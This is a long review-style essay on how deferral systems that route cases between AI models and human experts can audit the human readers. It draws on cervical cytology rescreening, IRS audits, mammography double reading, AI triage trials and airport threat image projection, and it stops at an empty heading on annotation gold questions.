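Laboratories that examine cervical smears have long audited human readers directly. A technician called a cytotechnologist checks each slide for abnormal cells. A supervisor must confirm abnormal findings, but most negative results rest on one person's reading. US federal regulations (eCFR) therefore require the laboratory to rescreen slides from at least 10% of the cases read as negative before it reports the results. The laboratory must select these cases randomly and include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. The results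 of this rescreening help to set each reader's workload limit, which the laboratory must reassess at least every six months. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) apply the 10% minimum to each cytotechnologist separately.

Auditors who mix random and high-risk cases need to weight the results to estimate an error rate. The CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US public health agency, describes a state laboratory that selected negative smears for rescreening in three ways. Rescreening found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and 13.6% of earlier smears from women later diagnosed with a high-grade lesion. Reporting the last figure as the laboratory's error rate would overstate the rate nearly twentyfold.

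Even rescreening 10% of negative slides provides little evidence about one reader. Someone who read the federal maximum of 100 slides a day for 125 days, with 90% negative, would have about 1,125 slides rescreened in six months. At the state laboratory's error rate of 0.7%, about eight of those would be errors, but chance alone could easily make the count three or fourteen.

Computer selection finds more errors for the same labour. In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997) tested a device that scores slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. Cytotechnologists at six centres rescreened all 14,914 slides, so the researchers could compare the device's top 10% with a random 10%. The top 10% contained three to five times as many missed abnormalities as the random 10%, but only 35% of all the missed abnormalities that rescreening found, and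 52% of the more serious ones. Patten worked for the device's maker.

A laboratory can combine the two methods. Suppose 10,000 negative slides include 100 errors, 35 of them in the computer's top 1,000. Rescreening those 1,000 slides plus a random 1,000 of the rest would find about 42 errors, if the second reader misses nothing. Each error in the random part counts as nine, so the estimated total is 100 on average, with a standard error of 23. Rescreening 2,000 slides chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a slightly smaller standard error, 20, but find only about 20 errors. Some laboratories do something similar to the combined method, according to CAP Today, by rescreening every negative smear from patients who test positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

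Later comparisons also found a benefit, but they differ on its size. Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, compared six months of AutoPap selection at one laboratory with the random 10% rescreened the previous year. Rescreening in both periods also included high-risk patients. The rate of detected errors rose 2.3-fold for borderline abnormalities and 5.6-fold for high-grade lesions, though there were only 13 high-grade lesions. Part of the increase may come from looking at more slides, because the laboratory rescreened about a quarter of negative smears (7,965 of 31,240) under the new system.

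A rival device, Papnet, did less well. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) describes a study of 5,478 smears in which the device found only a few more abnormalities than manual rescreening, at a relatively high cost. Chang and Blank reviewed the research, put the price at $40 a case, and thought the improvement too small to justify replacing the random 10%.

*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review…* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) tested three ways of finding missed abnormalities on 6,135 smears. The random review found 7, and selection by clinical risk found 32. Rapid prescreening, a quick look at every slide before the full reading, found 132 but took twice as long as the random review. Because the random review samples 10% of cases, each error it finds gets a weight of ten. This gives an estimate of 70 errors, but a count of 7 is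 compatible with a total of about 28 to 144.

### When the second reader misses the error too

Inverse-probability weights correct for which slides the laboratory picked, but not for mistakes in the reference answer. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used a trial with 25,124 slides to measure how often rescreening failed. Routine manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal cases, more than three times the rate for the first reading. The exact percentage is uncertain because it rests on only 11 detected cases. If it is right, a laboratory would find only 27 of every 100 errors among the rescreened slides, and weighting would not correct for the ones it missed.

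*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories claim to find well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies find a rate of around 80%. At their laboratory in Montreal, 51,792 smears got a quick look before the full reading. The researchers estimated the quick look's sensitivity from the abnormal cases that the full reader found, then divided the full reader's measured miss rate by that sensitivity. If the quick look catches half of the abnormal cases, each miss it reveals counts as two. The full reading's corrected sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, with individual readers ranging from 64% to 100%. These figures may still be too high, because an abnormality that one person misses is probably harder than average for the other to spot.

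British laboratories preferred to recheck all negative smears rapidly rather than fully rescreen 10% of them. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, mentions that at least two laboratories added known positive slides to the smears being rechecked. This tests the second reader, which ordinary rescreening cannot do.

AI has made it easy to look for errors without measuring how many there are. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran software over 25,104 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. The software flagged 5,289 apparent disagreements. An outside radiologist judged 47 to be relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. This is a useful safety check, but nobody reviewed a random sample of the other 19,815 X-rays. Those X-rays had no chance of being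 selected, so no weighting can turn the 35 confirmed misses into an error rate. Even if reviewers had checked a random 500 of them and found no misses, the rest could still have held about 120.

### Finding unpaid tax and estimating it

Tax audits raise the same sampling problem, although they check tax returns rather than the accuracy of human decision-makers. The US Internal Revenue Service runs about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separate targeted audits to collect it. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

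The study replayed the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if the agency could choose only 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with results arriving a year late. Its method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts the unpaid tax on each return and groups returns with similar scores. It draws groups with higher scores more often, picks a return at random within the group, and weights the result by the inverse of that return's selection probability. A setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The alternatives included always choosing the highest predictions, and epsilon-greedy selection, which here makes about a tenth of its choices at random.

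| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most tax found | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
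| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random picks only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |

The steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied 1.7 times as much as those from random selection. Henderson and colleagues could limit the variation by setting a minimum probability for each group, which prevents extreme weights.

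They consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, some of which have a legal duty to produce statistically valid figures. But an unbiased estimate is not always the most accurate. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 10% for epsilon-greedy with a model, 15% for random selection and 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling.

Averaging reduces random variation but not a constant bias. On these figures, Adaptive Bin Sampling would need about 15 periods to overtake epsilon-greedy if the estimates were independent. People's accuracy may change before then. A system that tracks people would probably need fewer periods, though, because right-or-wrong answers vary much less than tax bills, so large weights add less random variation.

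## Double reading and other audits in which the human answer does not decide

A parallel reading takes as much labour as a binding audit but leaves the decision unchanged. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) assume in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, 200 parallel readings would take four hours.

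A clinic can hardly ignore a radiologist who sees a tumour in a case that the model has cleared. In practice, someone has to review the disagreement, so the audit can still change the decision. But a careless answer does less harm than in a binding audit, because another person considers it first.

### Who sees whose answer

Breast screening has produced most of the evidence on second readings. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting or an arbiter usually settles the cases that either of them finds suspicious, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. The second reading is meant to find more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in one Dutch region, adding a second reader raised the number found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000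 examinations, and the share of women recalled for further tests from 3.0% to 3.6%. Double reading also gives the programme two human answers to every case, which it can use to monitor its readers.

The Dutch readings were blind: the second reader did not know the first reader's answer, so each answer is evidence about one person. But in many programmes the second reader can see what the first one decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in 1.1 million English examinations, about a third of which had a blind second reading. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blind and 74.7% if not. When the first reader did not recall her, seeing that decision made no difference. Second readers therefore seem to copy some recalls, and those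 cases skip arbitration because there is no disagreement to settle.

Part of the difference may come from the clinics, since most used only one arrangement. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), a difference that blinding the second reader cannot have caused.

In Scotland, second readers can choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. Agreement was not significantly linked to the number of cancers found, but the data contained only 712 cancers for 81 pairs of readers, fewer than nine per pair on average, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

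Arbitration determines what happens to the patient, but its outcomes are a poor measure of the readers' accuracy. The Scottish arbiter sees both earlier assessments, so a senior reader might win more disputes without being right more often. To track individual readers, a programme also has to keep each reader's original answer, because the decision after arbitration is the arbiter's.

A system that corrects an expert's answer before using it has to learn how each expert tends to be wrong, so it needs a different kind of evidence from double reading.

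### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two people answer yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two readers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, as do a reader who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 85.6% of the time. If agreement falls from one month to the next, the agreement rate alone does not show which reader has become less accurate.

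Agreement is even less informative when one answer is rare. English first readers recalled about 5% of women. A second reader who never recalled anyone would agree with them about 95% of the time and find no cancers.

A third reader makes it possible to work out all three accuracies without any reference answers. Write d = 2p − 1 for each reader, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula above then becomes

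agreement = (1 + d₁d₂) / 2.

Doubling the agreement and subtracting 1 gives c₁₂ = d₁d₂. The other two pairs give c₁₃ = d₁d₃ and c₂₃ = d₂d₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves d₁², so

d₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

If readers 1 and 2 agree on 86% of cases, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the three values of c are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Then d₁ is 0.9, which gives reader 1 an accuracy of 95%. The same steps give 90% for reader 2 and 80% for reader 3. The calculation assumes that the readers do better than guessing, because accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20% would produce the same agreement rates.

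It also depends heavily on the readers' errors being independent. Suppose 5% of cases mislead all three readers, their errors on the other cases are independent, and each reader is right on 90% of all cases. Each pair then agrees on about 90.5% of cases, and the formula puts every reader's accuracy at 95% because it in effect counts the shared errors as correct answers. Adding more readers does not help if the same cases mislead them too. Shared errors are likely in screening because subtle cancers are hard for everyone.

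A deferral system can also use the model's accuracy, which it can measure on old cases. Suppose the model is wrong on a share e of a group of cases, and a person disagrees with it on a share D. Where the model is right, every disagreement is an error by the person. The person's error rate can therefore differ from D only because of cases where the model is wrong, so it lies between D − e and D + e. This holds however the person's errors are related to the model's. If the model is right on 97% of cases and the person disagrees with it on 12.4%, the person's accuracy is between 84.6% and 90.6%. Parallel readings of cases the model handles confidently are therefore useful even without reference answers. Near the deferral boundary, where the model might be wrong on 30% of cases, the range is too wide to be useful.

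### When only some cases get a reference answer

Obtaining reference answers only for disagreements saves money, but it can make a person seem much less accurate than they are. Suppose that on 1,000 randomly chosen parallel readings, a model is right 97% of the time, a person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 124 cases, of which the person is right on 27 and the model on 97. Measured only on the disagreements, the person's accuracy would be 22%.

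The same 124 cases do give the correct difference in accuracy between the model and the person. The model is right in 70 more of them than the person, which is 7% of the 1,000 readings and equals the true gap between 97% and 90%. Cases on which the two agree don't affect the gap, even when both are wrong. When asking is free, the deferral rule depends only on this gap, so a system can decide who should handle a group of cases by checking only the disagreements, about an eighth of the parallel readings. If it also knows the model's accuracy on the whole group, it can subtract the gap to get the person's accuracy.

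This works only if the system divides by all the readings, the disagreements come from a random sample, and there is a reference answer that does not depend on what the two readers said.

Screening programmes usually obtain biopsies only from women whom they recall. A cancer that every reader misses is therefore not counted, which makes the readers look better than they are. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, is a clear example. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and any of the three could send a case to the consensus meeting. Doctors diagnosed 115 cancers. The two radiologists together flagged 105 of them (91.3%), the AI 102 (88.7%), and an average single radiologist 88 (76.5%). All three together flagged all 115,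 but this was guaranteed because the study counted only cancers that at least one of them had flagged.

Lehnen and colleagues mention that the German programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. If the two radiologists in the study had together found 71% of the cancers, there would have been about 148 cancers, and the average radiologist would have found about 60% of them instead of 76.5%.

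Waiting reduces this bias because some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. In a Swedish trial, ordinary double reading found 262 cancers among 52,872 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted a further 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 93 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, 2026). The sensitivity of double reading, the share of cancers it found, was therefore 262 out of about 355, or 73.8%.

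Interval cancers are still an imperfect reference answer for judging readers. They can take two years to appear, by which time the readers may have changed. Many were also not visible when the radiologists looked. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs when someone reviews the earlier mammogram.

### What AI triage leaves to compare

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading without AI or to a new procedure in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment.

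The new procedure worked well for patients. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report 338 cancers detected with AI and 262 without it, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. There were slightly fewer interval cancers with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

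It also removed most of the comparisons between radiologists. This is an inference from the trial's design, because Lång and colleagues call for monitoring the algorithm but do not discuss how single reading affects the monitoring of readers. Of the 53,043 examinations in the AI group, only 7.9% routinely got two human readings, compared with all of them before. These were the 3,800 that scored 10 and the 368 that got no score and so went through ordinary double reading.

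The examinations with two readings contain most of the cancers. In the trial's first 80,000 women, radiologists found 208 of the AI group's 244 cancers among examinations that scored 10. They found the other 36 among 36,815 examinations with lower scores. If the only reader of a low-scoring examination misses a cancer, there is no second reading to reveal the mistake. The reader may send an examination to a consensus meeting, but only after noticing something in it.

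During the trial, the control group made up for this loss. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the same people kept double-reading a random half of the women's examinations without AI. A programme that uses the new procedure for everyone loses that comparison. It could keep a small part of the comparison by sending a random 2% of the single-read examinations to a second, blind reader. Based on the trial's figures, this would take about 980 extra readings and reduce the saving in workload from 44.2% to 43.3%. But only about one of those examinations would contain a cancer that the first reader had found. The second readings would reveal unnecessary recalls much sooner than missed cancers, so cases with known answers may be a more practical way to check for missed cancers.

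*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme that kept two human readers for every woman. The study included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal, and displayed an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and saw its results only when they did. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used AI and 5.7 when neither did, with a similar recall rate.

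Every examination in PRAIM thus produced two human answers. Neither reader used AI for 201,079 women, one did for 152,970, and both did for 107,769. Only the first group allows a comparison of two people working without help. In the second, a disagreement may come from the software rather than a difference in skill. In the third, both readers saw the same tag and may have made the same mistake because of it. These distinctions follow from the study's design, but Eisemann and colleagues do not analyse the readers this way.

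The groups also contained different kinds of cases, because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to reweight the data to compare detection rates, and a comparison of readers would need a similar correction. There is also verification bias, because radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only later follow-up can show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

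Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the 56.7% of examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. The programme would miss 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in these examinations, and it would no longer collect human answers for examinations tagged as normal.

Other programmes might replace the second reader with AI. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found this arrangement to be the most common in the 13 studies they reviewed. A second radiologist usually looks only when the AI and the first reader disagree, so if both miss a cancer, no other person sees the case. Which reader the AI replaces also matters, because in the Danish data behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers had more experience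 than first readers and were more accurate on every measure.

| Arrangement | Examinations with two human answers |
|---|---|
| Standard double reading | All |
| Swedish trial, AI group | 7.9%, mostly those with the highest risk score |
| PRAIM | All, but one or both readers may have used AI |
| PRAIM, if nobody read examinations tagged as normal | 43.3% |
| AI replaces the second reader | Those on which the AI and the first reader disagree |

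### How second readers treat an AI's answer

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists respond differently to an AI than to a colleague. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. On each case they saw boxes around suspicious areas, drawn either by an AI system or by one of five other radiologists. The boxes looked the same, and the four radiologists were told who had drawn them in a random half of the cases.

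The second readers' accuracy depended strongly on whether the first answer was right. They judged each breast separately, which gave 1,760 decisions. The final answer was right in 1,246 of the 1,314 decisions (95%) where the first answer was right, but in only 213 of the 446 (48%) where it was wrong. The cases that the first reader got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of this gap. Even so, a score from such readings partly measures the quality of the first reader.

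Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. But after adjusting for whether the first answer was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that answer came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists examine an AI's answers more critically. The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. The second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses.

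The random disclosure is better evidence, since it does not depend on which errors the AI made. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, but none that a radiologist had marked. Distrust of AI does not obviously explain this, because in six of the 13 cases they did not know the source. These rates could differ in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer and readers may be less alert.

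To measure people's own accuracy, a system should record their answer before showing them anyone else's. PRAIM showed its alerts only after readers had recorded their answer, but its tags for normal examinations were visible from the start.

### Correcting an expert's answer before using it

*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, by Montreuil and colleagues, deals with numerical predictions such as temperatures. In each round, the system makes its own prediction h for free. It can use h, or it can pay an expert for an answer M. If it chooses the expert, it must fix a correction rule Δ before seeing M. The final prediction is then

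M + Δ(M − h),

so the size of the correction depends on how far the expert disagrees with the system. The true value becomes known after every round, whether or not the system asked anyone.

Suppose a forecaster's predictions are 3 degrees too high on average, and random variation adds 1 to the squared error. The forecaster's average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, compared with 4 for the system's own prediction. Subtracting the full 3 degrees would reduce the forecaster's error to 1. But if the system has so far learned to subtract only 1 degree, the error is 2² + 1 = 5, which is still higher than 4. A system that uses this comparison to decide whether to consult the forecaster will stop consulting before it has learned the rest of the correction, even though the forecaster's accuracy has not changed.

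The proposed algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, allows for this unfinished learning. It learns a correction from each expert's past answers and another from all experts together, and mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. It also limits how much a result can affect its estimates when it knows little about similar cases. It then asks the expert with the highest value of

predicted error of h − predicted error of the corrected answer − fee + bonus for uncertainty,

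provided that this value is above zero. The bonus keeps the system asking experts who might still turn out to be useful. Under the paper's assumptions, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T × log(T + 1), so the average loss per round compared with an ideal policy shrinks towards zero.

In tests on one synthetic dataset and three weather datasets, the algorithm's total cost was 2–7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. Most of the gain seems to come from the correction rather than the rule for choosing when to ask, since a simpler rule with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four datasets. On two of the weather datasets, the algorithm bought an answer in every scored round at the standard fee, so those runs provide little evidence about how it would recover after it had stopped asking.

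The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and fixed prediction models, not people. The guarantee assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed rule, which can depend on known circumstances such as the time of day. A person who slowly loses a skill would violate this assumption unless the system measured that loss. The feedback is also much better than in screening, where a programme learns the truth quickly only about the women it recalls.

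## What accuracy on easy cases says about accuracy on hard ones

Auditing a case that the model handles confidently measures a person's accuracy on work they will rarely get. The result can hardly change who handles such cases, because the model is almost always right on them. The deferral rule depends on the person's accuracy near the deferral boundary, where cases are harder, and audits of easy cases help estimate it only if accuracy on easy cases predicts accuracy on hard ones.

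### The squared-correlation formula

Suppose a system is unsure how accurate a reader is on boundary cases, and V is the variance that expresses this uncertainty. If accuracy on boundary cases and accuracy on easy cases vary together with correlation r, learning the easy-case accuracy exactly reduces the variance to

(1 − r²) × V.

If the system uses a straight line to predict accuracy on hard cases from accuracy on easy ones, a correlation of 0.3 between the two removes only 9% of the variance. The typical error is the square root of the remaining variance, so it shrinks by less than 5%.

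The table below starts from a typical error of 5 percentage points. The last column gives the number of boundary cases that a reader who gets about 80% of them right would have to answer directly to reduce the error by the same amount.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Remaining typical error | Boundary cases worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.8 points | 6 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 4.6 points | 12 |
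| 0.51 | 26% | 4.3 points | 22 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 3.0 points | about 110 |

If accuracy on easy cases has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy on boundary cases, even an unlimited number of easy audits improves the estimate of boundary accuracy only about as much as six scored answers to boundary cases would. A deferral system often has such answers already, because it sends people the cases just on their side of the boundary.

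The values 0.4 and 0.51 come from *Radiologists' interpretive skills in screening vs. diagnostic mammography* (Elmore, Cook and colleagues, 2016), which followed 468 US radiologists who read 2.2 million screening mammograms and 196,000 diagnostic ones, which investigate a symptom or other concern. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists' results on the two kinds had a correlation of 0.51 for sensitivity and 0.40 for specificity. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.80, so the share of variance removed could be anywhere from 5% to 64%. Screening mammograms are also not simply an easier version of diagnostic ones.

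These correlations compare different people, but tracking drift requires knowing whether one person's accuracy on easy and hard cases rises and falls together. Some radiologists may be better than others at reading both kinds of case, even if a bad month lowers a radiologist's accuracy on only one kind.

Real audits also measure easy-case accuracy with some error. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Measurement error reduces the share of variance removed from r² to r² times the reliability. With a correlation of 0.51 and a reliability of 0.7, that share drops from 26% to 18%.

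### Declines that easy cases reveal or miss

A general lapse of attention is easier to detect on easy cases than on hard ones, because an attentive reader hardly ever gets easy cases wrong. Suppose a tired reader guesses on one yes-or-no case in ten without looking properly. Accuracy might then fall from 99% to 94.1% on easy cases and from 80% to 77% on hard ones. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the lapse as in the earlier calculations, this would take about 70 audits of easy cases or about 1,140 of hard ones.

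Lapses of this kind seem to matter in visual searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Audits of easy cases can miss the loss of a particular skill. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy at recognising one unusual kind of tumour falls from 90% to 50%. If the model never handles such cases confidently, audits of confidently handled cases will not include any, and the radiologist's audit results will not change. Even if one audited case in 200 is of this kind, accuracy in the audits falls only from 99% to 98.8%, and detecting that drop takes about 16,000 audits.

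A loss of skill that affects every case can also be hard to detect from easy cases alone. If fatigue halves a reader's odds of being right on every case, accuracy on the hard cases drops from 80% to 67%, which would take about 63 audits to detect. Accuracy on the easy cases drops only from 99% to 98%, which would take about 790. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which scores near the maximum leave little room for differences to show. Auditing only easy cases, a team with 200 audits a week would need four weeks to detect the drop, and a single reader with 20 a week would need about nine months.

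### Rare targets and longer queues

Audits can also change the accuracy they measure, partly by changing what people see. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

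Professionals show a similar difference. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers added 100 mammograms with cancer to six radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a test where half the cases had cancer. Miglioretti and colleagues caution that the setting changed as well as the share of cancers.

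*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was larger in smaller studies, so the true average shift may be smaller.

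As a hypothetical example of such a shift, suppose a reader finds 88% of targets and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other cases when half the cases contain a target. If the reader becomes more cautious, with no change in ability, and finds only 70% of targets, the false-alarm rate falls to about 7%. In a stream with 1% targets, this caution raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 93%, so an audit that only counts right and wrong answers would show an improvement, even though the reader now misses two and a half times as many targets.

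Auditing easy cases makes targets rarer in a person's queue. Suppose people receive 500 deferred scans a week, 20% of which show disease, and the system adds easy scans, 1% of which show disease. The share of scans showing disease falls from 20% to about 15% with 200 audits a week, and to about 7% with 1,000. People might then miss more disease in the deferred scans, where their answers matter most.

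The size of this effect is unknown, because none of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined added audits to a deferral queue. The experiments compared sets of trials where targets were rare with sets where about half the trials had one, so target frequency differed by 25 to 48 percentage points. Larger differences produced larger shifts, so a drop in frequency from 20% to 15% probably matters much less. The shifts were also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A system that confirms each correct "normal" answer on an easy audit may therefore strengthen the expectation that nothing is there.

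Adding known targets has the opposite effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for target letters that appeared in few of the displays, and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. After each of these probes, the program showed the student where the target was. In one experiment with 32 students, probes raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%.

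However, when students searched for two letters and every probe contained the same one, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that probes drew students' attention to shapes like the probed letter and did not make them search more of the display. A clinic that inserts known cancers of one type might therefore improve its readers' detection of that type, and their scores on the inserted cases would overstate how well they find other types.

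Probes have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (known-answer cases) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms.

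### Being watched

People may also work differently when they know someone is checking them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, though it did not remove the low-prevalence effect. If readers can tell which cases are audits, their scores may reflect the extra care they take with those cases. They might also take less care with obviously easy cases if they know the model's answer will be used instead of theirs. Both are reasons to make audits look like ordinary work.

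But a test can also make people look worse. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in a later experiment. The nine radiologists, who had personally read some of the mammograms in their ordinary work, did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. An experiment may thus underestimate people's accuracy and exaggerate the differences between them.

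Miglioretti and colleagues found that, on the same mammograms, sensitivity was about equal in tests and in the clinic, while specificity was 62–69% in tests and 47–62% in the clinic. However, other radiologists had done most of the clinical readings. Because these studies disagree, no standard correction can convert a test score into a clinical one.

### Fictional threats in baggage X-rays

Testing people on cases with known answers avoids several problems of auditing easy cases. The tester can choose cases near the deferral boundary, include enough rare targets, and score answers immediately. But the chosen cases may differ from real ones, or people may treat them differently.

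Airports use planted test cases on a large scale. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. If the officer flags a suspected threat, the system reveals whether it was fictional, and the officer then inspects the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

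Because these tests occur during ordinary work, they can detect fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of projection data in which officers' hit rate, the share of threats they found, dropped by 2% after ten minutes of high workload and then declined ever faster. A single test at the start of a shift, or one every six months, would not have shown this decline.

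Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check of whether projection scores predict how well officers find real items, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared 728 officers' results on 1.2 million projected threats at one European airport with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The officers found 79% of those items. An officer whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

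The projection scores therefore help identify the better officers, but the hit rate was higher for projected threats than for real ones, so the scores overstate how many real threats officers find. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and results on covert tests in one dataset and no correlation in another.

Buser and colleagues also observed a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate rose over four years, officers' scores became more alike, and the number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189 per officer. A reliability of at least 0.8 is advisable when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 projected threats, and 82% of officers had seen fewer. The data could not show whether officers had become more skilled or had learned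 to recognise the stored images.

Some fictional threats are also easy to recognise as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. Of these, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the threat in a bag. An airport could make its tests more realistic by using only bags.

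*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large collection of representative threats and pooling enough results for each officer. Covert tests with real objects avoid the flaws of projected images, but people learn to spot these tests too. In *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration describes a long, repeated cycle in which testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones.

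### Gold questions in annotation work

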